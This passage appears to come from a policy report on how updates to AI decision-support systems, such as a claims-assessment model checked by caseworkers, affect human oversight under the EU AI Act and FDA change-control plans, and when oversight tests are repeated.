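Researchers simulated updates to models that predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. Each update raised accuracy, but the new models were right in only 40% to 76% of the cases the old ones had got right. The updates were drastic, increasing the training data from 200 examples to 5,000, so ordinary retraining should cause fewer new errors of this kind.

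The claims company can't rely on the score alone. If the new version makes errors on 30 claims that the old version got right, the score is still 9,820 ÷ 9,850, or 99.7%, because nearly all claims are easy. The company should count the new errors and list them by group.

Training can also reduce the new errors that an update introduces. Bansal and colleagues added a training penalty for each error that the old version didn't make. This often produced a model more compatible with the old one with little loss of accuracy, although very high compatibility reduced accuracy much more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapted the penalty to individual users, and the gains varied widely between them. Its simulated users were groups of records in a dataset, such as husbands and wives, so the results are weak evidence of how real people adjust to an update.

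### What the AI Act requires after release

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to run post-market monitoring, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* defines as collecting and reviewing experience from use to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Providers must use the data to check that the system still meets the high-risk requirements. These include Article 14 on human oversight, so a monitoring plan that covers only the model's accuracy is incomplete.

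The Act originally required the Commission to prescribe a binding template for the plan. The 2026 amendments replaced this with guidance that includes a template, which the European Union expects by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply to the claims system. The plan is still a compulsory part of the technical documentation.

The AI Act's monitoring rules are less strict than medical device law in one respect. Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, compared the two laws for a system that sorts prostate scans. Device makers must report statistically significant increases in non-serious incidents, but the AI Act contains no such duty. If wrong refusals at the agency rose by ten a week, the company would have to detect the increase through its own monitoring plan.

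A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. The Act defines it as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Schnurr, whose paper for the think tank CERRE had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, applies this definition to a retailer's tool for ranking job applicants. If the retailer also uses the tool for promotions and adds video analysis, the change is probably substantial. The answer is much less clear if the retailer retrains the tool on the latest applications, lowers the cut-off in the settings or receives a new underlying model from the vendor. In those cases, it depends largely on what the provider foresaw in the first assessment. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on this in June 2026.

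The claims company's update is a difficult case. If the share of errors that caseworkers catch falls from 60% to 36%, the update arguably affects compliance with Article 14, which would make it substantial. But the update looks like an improvement when the model is judged alone, so the company wouldn't know to ask whether it was substantial unless it also tested the overseers.

According to Schnurr, EU product guidance doesn't require a manufacturer to repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. This is easy to apply to a pump with a new start button. But after a company retrains an AI model, any recommendation may differ, so the company has to compare the old and new versions on the same claims before it can call anything unaffected.

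For systems that continue to learn, the Act exempts changes from reassessment if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this documentation must be. A vague description, such as "we will retrain regularly", would let the provider avoid reassessment while giving an authority almost no information.

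The cost of reassessment also discourages useful updates. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, this cost often leads makers of AI devices to sell them with a fixed model. The Act's transition rules discourage updates too, because a high-risk system sold before the application date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. A company with an older product therefore has a reason to leave known errors uncorrected. For the claims company, this reason lasts only until August 2030, when systems for public authorities must comply regardless.

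If the agency substantially modifies the system, for instance by retraining it on the agency's own claims, the agency becomes the provider. The original company then has to disclose known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. That disclosure should include the kinds of error that caseworkers missed in the planted-error test.

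### Change plans in the United States

The FDA has a more developed version of the same idea, the predetermined change control plan. Under the current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), a plan describes the intended modifications, the protocol for making and checking them, and their expected impact. Once the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, but it can't use the plan to add a new intended use or replace the model however it likes.

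According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the manufacturer must also explain how it will inform users and monitor performance, including what triggers a check and how it would restore the previous version.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made this way to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity and do no worse than its predecessor in any subgroup. The subgroup check would catch the claims company's problem if parents who share custody were one of the subgroups. But these criteria apply only to the software's output, so meeting them doesn't show whether doctors still recognise its mistakes.

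Few manufacturers use the plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found that only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that the public information on 72% of the plans covered all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan to notify users.

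Of the devices with a notification plan, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, and 33%, only about 11 of all 43 devices, used a notice on the interface. A nurse who has used a device for a year is unlikely to reread the instructions, so most of these updates could change how the device behaves without her knowing. The caseworkers need a short message on the screen: "From Monday, the system reads payslips more reliably. Check custody arrangements yourself."

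### Recalls and loss of skill

Data from use could show how often oversight fails, but so far they are limited. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) tracks 903 devices that the FDA authorised up to August 2024, of which manufacturers recalled 43 (4.8%).

Devices with reports of incorrect use had an estimated hazard ratio of 3.33, so at any given time their estimated risk of recall was about three times that of other devices. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.97 to 10.71, which includes both no difference (a ratio of 1) and a tenfold risk. The estimate for devices with missing information about clinical studies (1.39, interval 0.84 to 3.52) is no more conclusive, although the researchers' conclusion presents both as associations. The result for incorrect use is consistent with the view that misuse matters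 after release, but it is weak evidence.

Half of the recalls came more than 458 days after authorisation, and a quarter came after almost three years. A company that watched its system closely for a year and then stopped would have missed most of them.

Overseers can also lose the skills they need to catch errors. The IMDRF draft lists loss of clinical knowledge as a risk of relying on AI, and warns that such risks may develop over time and go unnoticed in testing and early use. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study of four Polish centres by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, which looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after.

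Critics replied that the centres had become much busier. They carried out 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, and tired or hurried doctors may find less. Because the study was observational, it can't separate the effects of lost skill and heavier workload. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took thousands of examinations to build. Separating the two causes matters less to the agency, because a new AI system may both reduce practice and increase workload.

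The company can check for lost skill by having caseworkers decide claims without the system, as the first group did in the planted-error test. That group correctly decided 70% of the claims from entitled claimants. Testing 90 such claims at the start and 90 a year later, at 30 hours a round, would give the company about an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%. It would probably miss a fall of six points, the size of the drop in the Polish study, because detecting that would take about 960 claims each time, or 320 hours.

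### When to repeat the overseer test

A full test takes 60 working days, too many to repeat for every update. After the custody update, the company only needs to know whether caseworkers catch enough of the other errors. Fifteen caseworkers could each check 11 claims in half a day, four of them with such errors. If they caught 36 of the 60 errors, the true rate would plausibly be between 47% and 71%, so even the low end would be just above the 46% that the update requires. As in the full test, repeated decisions by one person widen this range a little. This test takes less than eight working days in total.

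The rate at which caseworkers reject recommendations can be an inexpensive early warning that they are catching a smaller share of the model's errors, if the company interprets it correctly. With the old version they rejected 70 of 250 recommendations (28%), including 10 correct ones. With the new version they reject 39 of 230 (17%). The new model is better, so some drop is expected, but caseworkers who still caught 60% of its errors would reject about 58, and chance alone would rarely bring that below 45. Before each release, the company should use its own tests to calculate the expected number of rejections, then compare that number with the agency's logs. It needs a contract that gives it access to those logs.

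| Trigger | What to repeat | What the trigger rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version errs on claims the old one got right | The half-day test, with the new errors | Evidence from one experiment with online workers; the pass mark is arithmetic |
| A new screen, a lower threshold or less time per claim | The affected part of the full test | Long practice with medical devices |
| A change in benefit law, or twice as many claims outside the tested range | A blind sample, then the half-day test if it reveals a new kind of error | Evidence that shifts matter, as with the sepsis alerts; "twice" is judgement |
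| Rejections fall below the expected range | The half-day test | Statistics for the range; judgement that carelessness is a likely cause |
| Five successful appeals in a month for the same reason | A review of similar refusals, then a test with that error | Judgement |
| A year since the last test | The half-day test and 90 claims without the system | Judgement, with weak support from colonoscopy and a precedent in the yearly test for nuclear operators |

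The company could include the first three triggers in its first conformity assessment, along with the kinds of retraining it plans and the largest number of new errors it will accept in any group. Authorities could then check updates against a specific commitment, and the company would have a good argument that updates within it count as changes determined in advance.

The plan should also require the agency to return to the old version if caseworkers fail the half-day test after an update is already in use. Caseworkers know the old version's errors, and the company has to keep it ready to run. If the law has changed, however, the agency can't go back, because the old version was trained on the old rules. It would then have to switch the recommendations off and let caseworkers decide from the documents until a new version has passed.
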